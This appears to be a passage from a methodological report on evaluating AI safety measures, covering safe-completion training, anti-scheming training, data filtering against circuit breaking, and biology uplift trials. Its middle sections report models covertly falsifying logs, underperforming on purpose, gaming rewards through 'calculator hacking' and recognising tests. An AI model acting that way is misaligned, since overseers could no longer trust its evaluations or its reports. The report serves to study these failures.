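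The four systems have different refusal rates, which could confound some comparisons between them but not others. The oldest system refused the most production traffic and had the highest vulnerability rate, so greater strictness can't explain why the newer ones did better. But the newest system refused 0.050% of traffic, nearly 40% more than the 0.036% refused by the one before it, so a stricter threshold could explain part of its lower vulnerability rate. Cunningham and colleagues could check this by adjusting the thresholds until both systems refuse the same share of the same traffic, then repeating the attacks.

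Comparisons must match the whole system's refusal rate on harmless conversations, including the model's own refusals. On a sample of 1,000 harmless chemistry conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself refused 3.6% and the 2025 classifiers blocked another 3.4%, so a user would have met a refusal in 7% of them. If a newer model refused only 1%, its developer could use much stricter classifiers at the same total rate, and the change of model would be part of the reason they caught more attacks.

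## Released models against matched training runs: OpenAI's safe-completion study

Developers can't switch off a model's training and repeat a test, as they can with a classifier. To isolate the effect of a training method, they have to train a second model that differs from the first only in that method. Two models made this way are called matched training runs. In August 2025, OpenAI researchers used matched runs to test a new kind of safety training called safe-completion. They also compared two released models, one trained with the older refusal method and one with safe-completion. Both comparisons favour safe-completion, but the safety gain is larger between the released models than between the matched runs.

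### Rewarding the answer instead of the decision

OpenAI's refusal training rewarded a model for complying with harmless requests and refusing harmful ones. Whether the model complies can depend heavily on how the user words the request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about a circuit for igniting a material used in fireworks. OpenAI's o3, a refusal-trained model, refused a blunt version but supplied full specifications when asked for the same information in more technical terms.

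Safe-completion training evaluates the answer instead. During reinforcement learning, one automated grader scores the answer's safety, s, and another scores its helpfulness, h, each from 0 to 1. The reward is h × s. An answer can get a high h either by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives. To use invented scores, detailed instructions for something dangerous might receive 1 × 0 = 0, a curt refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a general overview without the dangerous details 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

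Even when the scores are multiplied, an answer that goes slightly too far can earn the higher reward if it is helpful enough. An answer that scores 0.8 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness, for example, would earn 0.72, more than the overview's 0.6. The method therefore discourages severe violations much more strongly than mild ones.

Safe-completion training changes the reward and also the example answers that the model imitates before reinforcement learning. Under the older method, these answers either comply or refuse, while the new ones can also give a restricted, high-level answer. OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour. The old policy required the model to refuse requests that resembled a search for advice on wrongdoing, and the new one forbids answers that would materially help someone do harm. The matched runs therefore test the new examples, the new reward and perhaps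 the new policy together.

### Two pairs of models

The matched runs used a setup like that of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. They had the same architecture, pre-training data and amount of safety training, and otherwise the same post-training data. The released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differ in architecture, training data and overall capability.

Yuan and colleagues gave both pairs about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. A grading model classified each prompt as benign, malicious or dual-use (meaning the user's intent is unclear). Each model answered every prompt four times, and a grading model checked the answers against OpenAI's content policies. The study also included a set of 620 prompts related to biological risk. Separately, human reviewers who hadn't seen the policies rated answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

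| Change from refusal training to safe-completion | Matched runs | o3 to GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety, benign prompts** | Similar | Better |
| **Safety, dual-use prompts** | Better | 9 points better |
| **Safety, malicious prompts** | Similar | 10 points better |
| **Helpfulness of safe answers (scale of 1 to 4)** | Small gains on benign and dual-use prompts, over 1 point on malicious ones | Better on all three |
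| **Severity of unsafe answers** | Lower on all three | Lower on all three |
| **Biological risk prompts** | Similar safety, about 0.5 points more helpful | Safer and more helpful |
| **Answers that reviewers rated safe** | 87% → 90% | 85% → 90% |
| **Reviewers' average safety score (0 to 3)** | 2.51 → 2.57 | 2.46 → 2.59 |
| **Answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe** | Down by 33% | Down by 50% |
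| **Reviewers' choice of the more helpful answer** | 53% chose safe-completion, 30% refusal training | 56% chose GPT-5 Thinking, 32% o3 |

The two comparisons show most differences running in the same direction. In both, safe-completion is associated with more helpful answers, milder failures and better safety on dual-use prompts, which were the main reason for developing it. Because the matched runs differ in little besides the training method, they are good evidence that safe-completion can produce these changes.

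The two comparisons disagree about malicious prompts. GPT-5 Thinking was 10 points safer than o3 on these prompts, but the matched runs were about equally safe overall, and safe-completion did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit acts. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably low in severity, as one would expect from a reward that allows mild violations.

### How much of GPT-5's gain came from the method

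The 10 points may come from something else about GPT-5 that made it safer, such as better reasoning or different training data. Alternatively, as Yuan and colleagues suggest, the method may work better in a stronger model, which would be an interaction between the model and the method. The released models are an older one with refusal training and a newer one with safe-completion training. The matched runs use a third model, so they don't supply either of the missing combinations. To separate the explanations, OpenAI would have to give the pre-trained GPT-5 model refusal training, which would mean repeating the later stages of training but not the first.

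In the human ratings, the average safety score rose by 0.060 between the matched runs and by 0.128 between the released models. If the method had the same effect in both, it would account for a little under half of the rise from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking. The published standard errors give a 95% interval of about 0.03 to 0.11 for the difference between the two gains, so noise in the ratings probably doesn't explain the difference. The true interval may be wider, because three to five reviewers rated the same answers and their ratings aren't independent.

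The two comparisons differ much less on helpfulness. Safe-completion led by 23 percentage points in the matched runs, and GPT-5 Thinking led by 24. The simplest reading is that the training method explains most of the gain in helpfulness but only part of the gain in safety. This is still a guess, since the method could have had a weaker effect in GPT-5 while other changes to the model made up the difference.

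This would have been hard to discover from OpenAI's publicity. In *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, its announcement of the method, OpenAI charts only o3 and GPT-5 Thinking and credits safe-completion training with substantial improvements in both safety and helpfulness. In its system card for GPT-5, OpenAI mentions both comparisons but gives one list of benefits for the two together. The list is right about the directions of the effects but doesn't show that their sizes differ.

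Even the matched result rests on only one model for each method. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the data, so two runs of an identical recipe can produce somewhat different models. The standard errors cover uncertainty about prompts and ratings but not variation between training runs. The equivalent in the Bangladesh trial would be treating one village and comparing it with one other, however many people lived in each. The differences in helpfulness are probably too large for this to matter, but the three-point difference in safety might disappear if the training were repeated several times.

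### Averages over safe answers only

Yuan and colleagues average helpfulness only over safe answers, so that a model gets no credit for unsafe help. But the training method affects which answers are safe, so the two models' averages cover different sets of answers.

Suppose a refusal-trained model gets 100 dual-use prompts. It answers 60 safely and completely (4 points each for helpfulness), refuses 20 (1 point each) and answers 20 unsafely. Its average over the 80 safe responses is 260/80 = 3.25. Now suppose safe-completion replaces only the 20 unsafe answers, giving safe general advice worth 2 points each. The average falls to 300/100 = 3.0, even though the other 80 responses are unchanged. Safe-completion scores lower in this example despite removing the unsafe answers, so the gains that Yuan and colleagues found on dual-use prompts may understate the improvement.

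Severity has the opposite problem, because Yuan and colleagues measure it mainly among unsafe answers. On the biological risk prompts, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers could have led to moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking. A model could lower that share by adding mild failures. If 10 of its 20 unsafe answers were severe and it then produced 20 more mild ones, the share would fall from 50% to 25%, with the same number of severe answers. For the main set of prompts, Yuan and colleagues also measure severity over all answers, and the shift towards milder harm remains.

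### Training that makes a model notice tests

Matching removes differences that developers introduce alongside a training method, but the method itself can have side effects that distort the test. This is a concern about a September 2025 study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, trained models not to scheme, that is, not to covertly pursue goals their developers didn't intend. They used a form of deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written rules before it answers. Safe-completion also builds on deliberative alignment.

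According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*, the training reduced deceptive behaviour in models such as o3 and o4-mini from around 13% to 0.4%. The models' written reasoning showed that they often recognised they were being tested. The researchers showed that this recognition itself lowers the rate of scheming, so part of the drop might disappear in real use.

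In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a follow-up OpenAI published in March 2026, Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe several of the study's tests. In one, a model records values above a permitted limit and has an incentive to falsify the log. In another, it learns that it will lose some of its abilities if it scores well on a set of questions, and the testers check whether it underperforms on purpose. These situations are unusual enough that a capable model may well suspect it is being tested.

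Test awareness is not a co-intervention, because the experimenters don't add it separately from the training. If two models differ only in anti-scheming training, that training causes any systematic difference in how often they recognise a test. Comparing them therefore still gives a valid estimate of the training's total effect in these tests, including any part that depends on recognition.

The result may not apply to real use, where there is no test for the model to recognise. Let a be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, x its rate of covert actions in those runs and y its rate in the others. The overall rate in the test is ax + (1 − a)y, but the rate in real use may be closer to y. The following two invented examples show how the overall test rate could fall from 13% to 0.4%.

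| Invented rates | Before training | After training, case A | After training, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Runs in which the model recognises the test (a)** | 20% | 60% | 96% |
| **Covert actions in those runs (x)** | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| **Covert actions in the other runs (y)** | 15% | 1% | 10% |
| **Covert actions in all test runs** | 13% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

If the model behaves in real use as it does in tests it doesn't recognise as tests, the training lowers covert actions from 15% to 1% in case A but only to 10% in case B. The published drop fits both cases equally well.

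### Why adjusting for awareness is difficult

One remedy is to compare only the runs in which a model doesn't recognise the test. This changes what the comparison estimates, from the total effect of the training to the part that doesn't depend on recognition. That part is arguably more relevant to real use, but the estimate may be wrong because the excluded runs aren't a random sample.

For example, suppose that half of the test scenarios are crude and half are realistic, and that an untrained model never recognises either kind as a test. It acts covertly in 25% of the crude scenarios and 5% of the realistic ones, or 15% overall. After training, the model recognises every crude scenario and behaves well there, but nothing changes in the realistic ones. The rate of covert action in unrecognised runs then falls from 15% to 5% because those runs no longer include crude scenarios, even though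 training hasn't changed how the model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. Counting only the attacks that a browser agent encounters creates the same problem. Comparing the models scenario by scenario would reduce it.

Recognition is also hard to measure, because a model may show internal signs of recognizing a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained probes on the activations of six open models to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. The probes did better than chance in all six models, but their scores on individual prompts had correlations below 0.19 with whether the model wrote about a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also finds that different measures of awareness barely correlate.

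Researchers can instead try to change awareness directly and see how behaviour responds. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) did this with QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*. They found the neurons (individual units of the network) whose activity differed most between passages that mention a test and other passages. They then held each of those neurons at its average activity in the other passages. The model almost stopped mentioning tests and refused fewer harmful requests.

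Refusals also fell on questions where the model had never mentioned a test. When Feng and colleagues held 30,000 selected neurons fixed, the refusal rate on these questions dropped from 56.5% to 46.4%, and to 54.5% when they held random neurons fixed. Some of the selected neurons also contribute to refusal directly, so the intervention bundled a change in test recognition with a direct change in refusal. The fall in refusals therefore doesn't show that the model had been refusing because it recognised the tests.

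To separate the causes of the drop in refusals, Feng and colleagues added a condition that held the neurons fixed but preserved their direct contribution to refusal. Over 440 questions with three runs each, this contribution accounted for 48% to 57% of the drop, depending on how many neurons they held fixed. The loss of written remarks about tests accounted for 4% to 10%, which was not clearly different from zero. The remaining 39% to 47% is an upper limit on the effect of unwritten awareness, since other internal changes could have caused some of it. The results show that an intervention on a model's awareness can also change its behaviour through mechanisms other than awareness. They come from one model and concern refusals, so they don't show how much of the anti-scheming result depends on awareness.

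### Where the awareness comes from

A model can become more aware of tests without safety training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied a stage of o3's training that came before any safety training and aimed only to improve the model's abilities. During this stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Awareness doesn't always improve behaviour in tests, however. In at least one scenario, a survey on which the model could give false answers to a safety board, it reasoned more and more about oversight but misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start.

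A near-matched pair of open models gives a similar result. OLMo 3.1 has the same base model and training data as OLMo 3 and differs only in having about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* cites a study by the company Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute in which OLMo 3.1 mentioned tests nearly twice as often as OLMo 3. Any two released models with different amounts of reinforcement learning, including o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, may differ in how often they mention tests. This is probably a smaller problem for the safe-completion study than for the anti-scheming study, because real users wrote the safe-completion prompts.

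How awareness changes during later safety training depends on the test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the version of o3 from the end of that earlier stage with the released version. They counted "metagaming", which is broader than awareness and covers any reasoning about grading or oversight from outside the test's scenario.

| Test (share of runs) | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
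| **Falsifying a log** | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| **Underperforming on purpose** | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

The log test results look excellent, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for the right reasons or learned not to write down its reasoning about oversight. The same doubt applies to newer models. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research found written awareness of alignment tests in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The drop could mean that the newer model is aware of the tests less often, or that it writes about them less often.

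### Testing on real conversations

Testers can use material that gives a model little reason to suspect a test, instead of adjusting for test awareness afterwards. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details and had a new model write the next reply. The new model showed signs of test awareness about as rarely as models do in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests.

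Williams and colleagues then checked their predictions against what happened after release. They considered types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. Where they could compare the two methods, replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Replaying conversations also produced some large errors. The predicted rate of "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the reward, was 1.7 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors seem to have come from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that worked slightly differently.

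OpenAI could apply this method to a matched pair by replaying the same conversations with a refusal-trained model and a safe-completion model. The difference between their responses would directly estimate how the training affects ordinary use. The method would be less informative for anti-scheming training, because ordinary conversations seldom give a model a reason to falsify a log or hide its abilities. Researchers would still have to construct those situations and make them realistic enough that the models don't recognise them as tests.

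## Testing two mitigations separately and together: data filtering and circuit breaking

OpenAI's matched runs varied one training method. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) varied two mitigations, training models with both, with each alone and with neither. They studied open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter them. A separate classifier offers little protection for such models, because anyone who downloads the model can leave the classifier out.

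One mitigation was data filtering, which removes hazardous text from the training data so that the model never learns it. The other was circuit breaking, a later training step that adds small sets of parameters at six of the model's 32 layers. These parameters learn to leave the model's activations unchanged on harmless text but turn the activations in an unrelated direction on hazardous text, which disrupts the processing that would produce a harmful answer. In some models, the researchers also used latent adversarial training, in which they disturbed the activations to provoke harmful output and trained the model to resist.

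EleutherAI led the study, and its post about the work, *Deep Ignorance*, points out that some companies report filtering their data for safety, but none gives a precise measure of the effect.

### Which combinations exist

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and could be trained in about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips. The computing contract for all the pretraining runs cost $476,000. Training used 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens with more science and instructions in a phase called annealing.

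Both filters use a list of 6,178 terms typical of papers on hazardous biology. The strong filter removes every document that contains at least two of them, which eliminated 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of annealing documents. The weak filter works the same way in pretraining, but in annealing a classifier checks the flagged documents and restores those that appear harmless, so only 4.96% are removed.

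| Filtering | No further mitigation | Circuit breaking | Circuit breaking and adversarial training | Adversarial training alone | False biology documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | Trained | Trained | Trained | – | – |
| **Weak** | Trained | Trained | Trained | – | – |
| **Strong** | Trained | Trained | Trained | – | Trained |

A dash marks a combination missing from the researchers' list of models. The first three columns form a complete factorial design. No listed model uses adversarial training without circuit breaking, so the study can show what adversarial training adds to circuit breaking but not what it does alone.

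All the models have the same architecture and were trained on the same number of tokens. To reach that number, the filtered models were trained on some of the remaining text twice, so the comparison measures the effect of replacing the flagged documents with repeated text from the rest of the data. In two tests of the term list, only 58% and 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous, so the strong filter also removes a good deal of ordinary biology.

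### What filtering did by itself

O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public test of biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Each question has four answers, so guessing scores 25%. They dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly without seeing the question. In a second version, called cloze, the researchers compare the probability the model assigns to each answer, without showing it the options together.

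| Filtering, without circuit breaking | Multiple choice | Cloze | General ability (average of four tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| **Weak** | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |
| **Strong** | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |

The strong filter lowers the cloze score to the level of guessing, with little change in general ability. On multiple choice, both filtered models still score about 10 points above guessing. Some of that margin may come from test-taking skill, which can still help on the remaining questions.

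Filtering might also have lowered the score by removing exam-style text, which would leave the model with less training on the format. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models further on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents. The unfiltered model rose from 43.55% to 45.62% and the filtered one from 33.87% to 35.83%. The gap between them went from 9.68 to 9.79 points, an interaction of about a tenth of a point, so less training on the format doesn't explain the filtered model's lower score.

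The filter is itself a bundle, because it was applied in both pretraining and annealing. The researchers tried strict and loose versions in each phase. Loosening the annealing filter raised the cloze score by 2.3 points when the pretraining filter was strict and by 0.6 when it was loose. With about 1,100 questions and one model per combination, the gap between those two increases could easily be chance. More importantly, no model had filtering in only one phase, so these results can't show whether it would have been enough to filter only the annealing data, which has a tenth as much text as the pretraining data.

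### Where each mitigation covers the other

O'Brien and colleagues plot the circuit-breaking results but don't print the numbers, so readers can't calculate most of the interactions exactly. Their descriptions do show which mitigation works against which attack.

| Test | Filtering alone | Circuit breaking alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cloze questions** | At the level of guessing | Slightly worse than filtering | Little change from filtering |
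| **Prompts with worked examples** | Some protection | Better protection | Robust |
| **Answer supplied in the prompt** | No protection | Protects | Protects |
| **Further training on hazardous text** | Strong resistance | Weak resistance | Perhaps slightly better than filtering |
| **Further training, then answer supplied** | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The cloze result gives a rough estimate of the interaction between filtering and circuit breaking. The strong filter removes 11.9 points, which leaves no performance above guessing for circuit breaking to remove. Circuit breaking alone removes slightly less than 11.9 points, nearly all of which the filter also removes.

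The reason to use both is that each resists an attack the other is weak against. A filtered model lacks the hazardous knowledge but can still use a passage that supplies it in the prompt. Circuit breaking interferes with that use, but further training quickly undoes it, even on harmless text. Filtering held up against more than ten times as much hostile retraining as the post-training methods did.

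How much the two mitigations interact therefore depends on how testers combine the results for different attacks into one figure. Suppose each mitigation stops one kind of attack completely and does nothing against the other.

| Invented success rates | Retraining the model | Supplying the text | Average of the two | Attacker picks the better one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither mitigation** | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
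| **Filtering** | 0% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| **Circuit breaking** | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| **Both** | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On average, each mitigation removes 50 points and the pair removes 100, so there is no interaction. Against an attacker who picks the better method, neither mitigation removes anything alone, but together they remove 100 points. The interaction is then −100, because the pair removes 100 points more than the separate effects combined. Against an attacker who retrains the model and also supplies the text, all the real models failed, and the pair may protect no better than either mitigation alone. O'Brien and colleagues add that someone who already has the text gains little from the model, since they could read it themselves.

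Another combination did worse than filtering alone. The researchers mixed deliberately false biology documents into the annealing data of the strongly filtered model, hoping to mislead anyone who tried to extract hazardous knowledge. This often raised its score on the hazardous questions. They suspect the documents made the model more attuned to biology and better at exploiting clues in the test. They list no unfiltered model trained on the false documents, so it is unclear whether the documents fail in general or only when combined with filtering.

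### Removing a component or never including it

Researchers can estimate a component's effect by removing it from a finished system (ablation) or by building one system with the component and another without it. The two methods may give different results because later training can adapt to the component.

Suppose a developer gives a model a standing safety instruction throughout its refusal training, and the finished system answers 5% of harmful requests. Removing the instruction raises this to 40%, because the model has learned to refuse mainly when it sees the instruction. If the developer had never used the instruction, the same training might have taught the model to refuse without it, and the rate might have been 8%. The instruction's effect is then 35 percentage points when measured by ablation, but 3 when measured against a system trained without it.

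Ablation can also make a useful instruction look worthless. A model may learn the instructed behavior so thoroughly during training that removing the instruction changes nothing, even though a model trained without it would have answered 20% of the requests. Ablation is the right test for finding out what happens if a component breaks or an attacker removes it, but a developer deciding whether to include the component in the next system needs to compare systems built separately with and without it.

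Filtering can't be removed from a finished model, so O'Brien and colleagues had to train the filtered and unfiltered models from scratch. Training a filtered model on the missing text at the end would not produce an equivalent to the unfiltered model. The filtered models resisted later training on hazardous text, which suggests that a model learns much less from late exposure than from seeing the text from the start.

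Circuit breaking came last, so no later training could adapt to it. Removing it would give the same model as never adding it, so an ablation could use either method. That would change if a developer continued training afterwards. Even harmless training quickly undoes circuit breaking, so an ablation at the end might find no effect, although the mitigation had worked at first.

The researchers also trained circuit breaking separately on each filtered and unfiltered model, so it could adapt to what remained after filtering. The measured effect of combining the two mitigations includes this adaptation, as it should for a developer who plans to use both.

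Filtering can make later safety training less effective. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which researchers filtered out toxic and other harmful text and then trained the models for safety. Some of these models were easier to attack through prompts than unfiltered models with the same safety training. The researchers proposed that a model may need to have seen bad behaviour to learn to avoid it.

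When O'Brien and colleagues tested two of these models, each with 1.7 billion parameters, the filtered one was only slightly more resistant to hostile retraining and much more vulnerable to prompts with worked examples. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request. This fits both sets of results, but the models also differed in size and training, and nobody has yet compared the two kinds of filtering in one model.

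### Predicting whether defences conflict

Training every combination is expensive, so it would help to know in advance which mitigations conflict. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024) propose a way to predict this in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, which *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published in 2025. They say that two defences conflict if combining them makes at least one less effective at its own job. Overlap, as when refusal training and a classifier stop the same requests, is not a conflict in this sense.

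A simple rule would be that defences are compatible if they act at different stages: before, during or after training. Duddu and colleagues replace it with a short series of checks:

1. If both defences act at the same stage, they conflict when the later one changes the whole model or dataset, because it overwrites the earlier one's work. A later defence that changes only particular records, or nothing, causes no conflict.
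2. If they act at different stages, they are compatible unless the earlier one relies on something that is normally an attack.
3. If the earlier one does rely on an attack, they conflict when the later one protects against that attack.

Watermarking is an example of the last check. A model's owner can train it to give a chosen wrong answer whenever an image contains a certain white patch, and later use this to prove ownership. Attackers plant backdoors in the same way, so a defence that removes backdoors also removes the watermark. In a test on pictures of clothing, the watermarked model gave the chosen answer on 99.9% of images with the patch. After the owner fine-tuned it to remove backdoors, it did so on about 10%, no more often than a model that never had a watermark.

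Duddu and colleagues first compared their predictions with results from earlier research on eight combinations, six of which Szyller and Asokan had tested in *Conflicting Interactions among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*. The new method predicted seven of the eight correctly, and the simple rule predicted four. However, Duddu and colleagues had used earlier research to design the method, so its success on these combinations is weak evidence that it predicts well.

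The researchers then ran a better check by testing 30 pairs themselves, and the method predicted 27 correctly. That count overstates the method's accuracy, because 22 of the pairs were compatible and always answering "compatible" would have got those right. The method identified all the compatible pairs but only five of the eight conflicts, which gives a balanced accuracy (the average of the two success rates) of 81%. All three errors were missed conflicts, which are more dangerous than false alarms because a developer would deploy the pair believing that both defences still worked.

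Adjusting the defences' settings resolved one of the missed conflicts, which raised balanced accuracy to 86%. All five conflicts the method caught involved a watermark followed by a defence that removes backdoors, so they test little more than one mechanism.

One of the missed conflicts involved adversarial training, which teaches a model to classify deliberately altered images correctly. Duddu and colleagues followed it with pruning, which deletes parameters to remove backdoors. The model's accuracy on altered images fell from 77% to 46% for clothing and from 37% to zero for faces. The method predicted no conflict because adversarial training doesn't rely on an attack. Duddu and colleagues suspect that pruning deleted parameters that the model also needed for robustness.

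Conflicts of this kind seem quite possible in language models, where refusal training and circuit breaking both change how the same network processes a request. But Duddu and colleagues tested only small image classifiers and two pairs of defences on census data, and left language models to future work. Only four of their eleven defences could be used on the census data. They also left out ten pairs in which both defences act during training. Their method marks all such pairs as conflicts, so it would presumably also mark most pairs of mitigations that developers train into a language model, including many that work well together.

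In image classification, each picture also has a single correct label, so it is fairly easy to tell whether a defence still works. For a language model, a defence can work against one attack and fail against another, as happens with filtering and circuit breaking. The method would predict that these two are compatible, because they act at different stages and filtering doesn't rely on an attack. Most of the results from O'Brien and colleagues agree with this. But by the same reasoning, filtering out toxic text before safety training should also be compatible with that training, and this combination made some models easier to attack.

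## Human trials of AI assistance in biology

To benefit from a model's hazardous answer, a person has to understand it, notice its mistakes and have the manual skill to act on it, so counting such answers doesn't show how much they would help. Uplift trials measure this help directly by giving the AI to some people and not to others. The largest such trial in a biology laboratory at the time of its publication in early 2026 found no clear benefit. The trial didn't test the AI's mitigations, so this result isn't evidence that they work.

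### Why the comparison group gets the internet

Researchers usually give both groups in a trial access to the internet and only one group the AI. This is an add-on comparison with the internet as its background. Textbooks, research papers and instructional videos are already online, so if researchers compared AI users with people who had no reference material, they would credit the AI with much that a search engine also provides.

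The right control group depends on the decision the trial is meant to inform. A control group with only the internet is suitable for estimating how much AI helps altogether. A company deciding whether to release one more model needs a control group that also has the other models its potential users already have. As with usual care for sepsis, this baseline improves over time, so a new model could add less than an old one did even if it is more capable.

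### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. In the summer of 2025, participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

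Both arms had the same internet access, and neither had technical help from staff. Staff assessed the results without knowing which arm each sample came from. The arms differed, or might have differed, in several other ways.

| | Internet arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| **People randomised** | 76 | 77 |
| **AI models** | Blocked, including AI summaries in search results | Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI models |
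| **Models added during the trial** | None | GPT-5 from session 28, Claude Opus 4.1 from session 35 |
| **Classifiers** | – | Switched off |
| **Refusal training** | – | No change reported |
| **Training in the use of AI** | Four hours, with no AI to use afterwards | The same four hours, then AI access |
| **Workspace** | Separate from the AI arm | Separate from the internet arm |
| **Knowledge of own group** | Yes | Yes |
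| **People with a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification** | 3 | 12 |

Everyone took the LLM training course before randomisation, so it can't have biased the comparison. The training might look like a co-intervention because Hong and colleagues at one point describe the AI arm as having AI access "with LLM training". It does limit the result to people with about four hours of instruction.

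The difference in degrees arose by chance and would, if anything, favour the AI arm. The separate workspaces could have affected the results if one had better equipment or a more helpful atmosphere, though nothing in the paper suggests this.

The researchers report that the models ran without classifiers but don't describe any change to refusal training, so the models could presumably still decline requests. In the notation of the four-cell table, the AI arm probably had r = 1 and c = 0.

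### What the null result supports

Four of the 77 people in the AI arm (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet arm (6.6%). Hong and colleagues also report results for each task.

| Outcome | AI minus internet, in points (95% interval) | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| **All three core tasks** | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| **Measuring small volumes** | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
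| **Growing cells** | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| **Assembling DNA** | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| **Producing a harmless virus** | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| **Measuring RNA** | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

The main result is fairly informative in percentage points. The researchers had planned for a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, and a survey of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted a rise from 12% to 27%. The interval excludes both gains. It excludes much less in relative terms, since AI users might have been anywhere from a quarter to 2.6 times as likely to finish. Someone concerned about a rare catastrophe might care more about the ratio, because even a small absolute rise could multiply the number of people able to cause one.

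So few people finished that the trial had little statistical power. The researchers calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It's fair to conclude that eight weeks of access to these models didn't give novices the large advantage that experts expected, but the models may still have helped.

There are some signs that AI assistance helped. More AI users grew cells successfully (68.8% against 55.3%, one-sided p = 0.059). Among people who completed the required number of sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). However, the researchers tested several tasks and did not adjust for multiple tests. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI, and both p-values are well above it.

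AI users were also ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps within the tasks. These 22 comparisons are far from independent, because the steps in a task follow one another and a person who gets far counts as a success at every earlier step. When the researchers modelled progress in each task as a whole, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped, depending on the task.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They conclude that effects above 2.6-fold are unlikely. This limit may not hold for the hardest tasks, because the ratio can be much larger when almost nobody succeeds without AI. By contrast, more than half of the internet group grew cells, so no assistance could have raised success at that task more than 1.8-fold.

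The task results also depend on one another, because participants could try to produce the virus only after successfully growing cells. An advantage in growing cells could therefore carry over to virus production. Because the researchers counted everyone they had randomised, the 6.3-point difference is still a fair estimate of AI's total effect on virus production, but it doesn't show that AI helped with that task itself.

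Models of the time had outperformed experts on written biology tests. Hong and colleagues suggest that the result was still weak because novices can't tell when an answer is wrong or what to ask next. In the DNA task, models often gave incorrect sequences and materials. AI users submitted their first request for materials sooner than internet users, but they asked for the correct ones at a similar rate. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video is better than text for teaching manual skills. The researchers warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, since both the models and people's skill in using them are improving.

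### A smaller study at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five used only the internet. Three of the five with o1 completed a three-day task on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

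If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, four AI users had succeeded. The paper gives the control group's total as three, but the successes it reports for each attempt add up to two.

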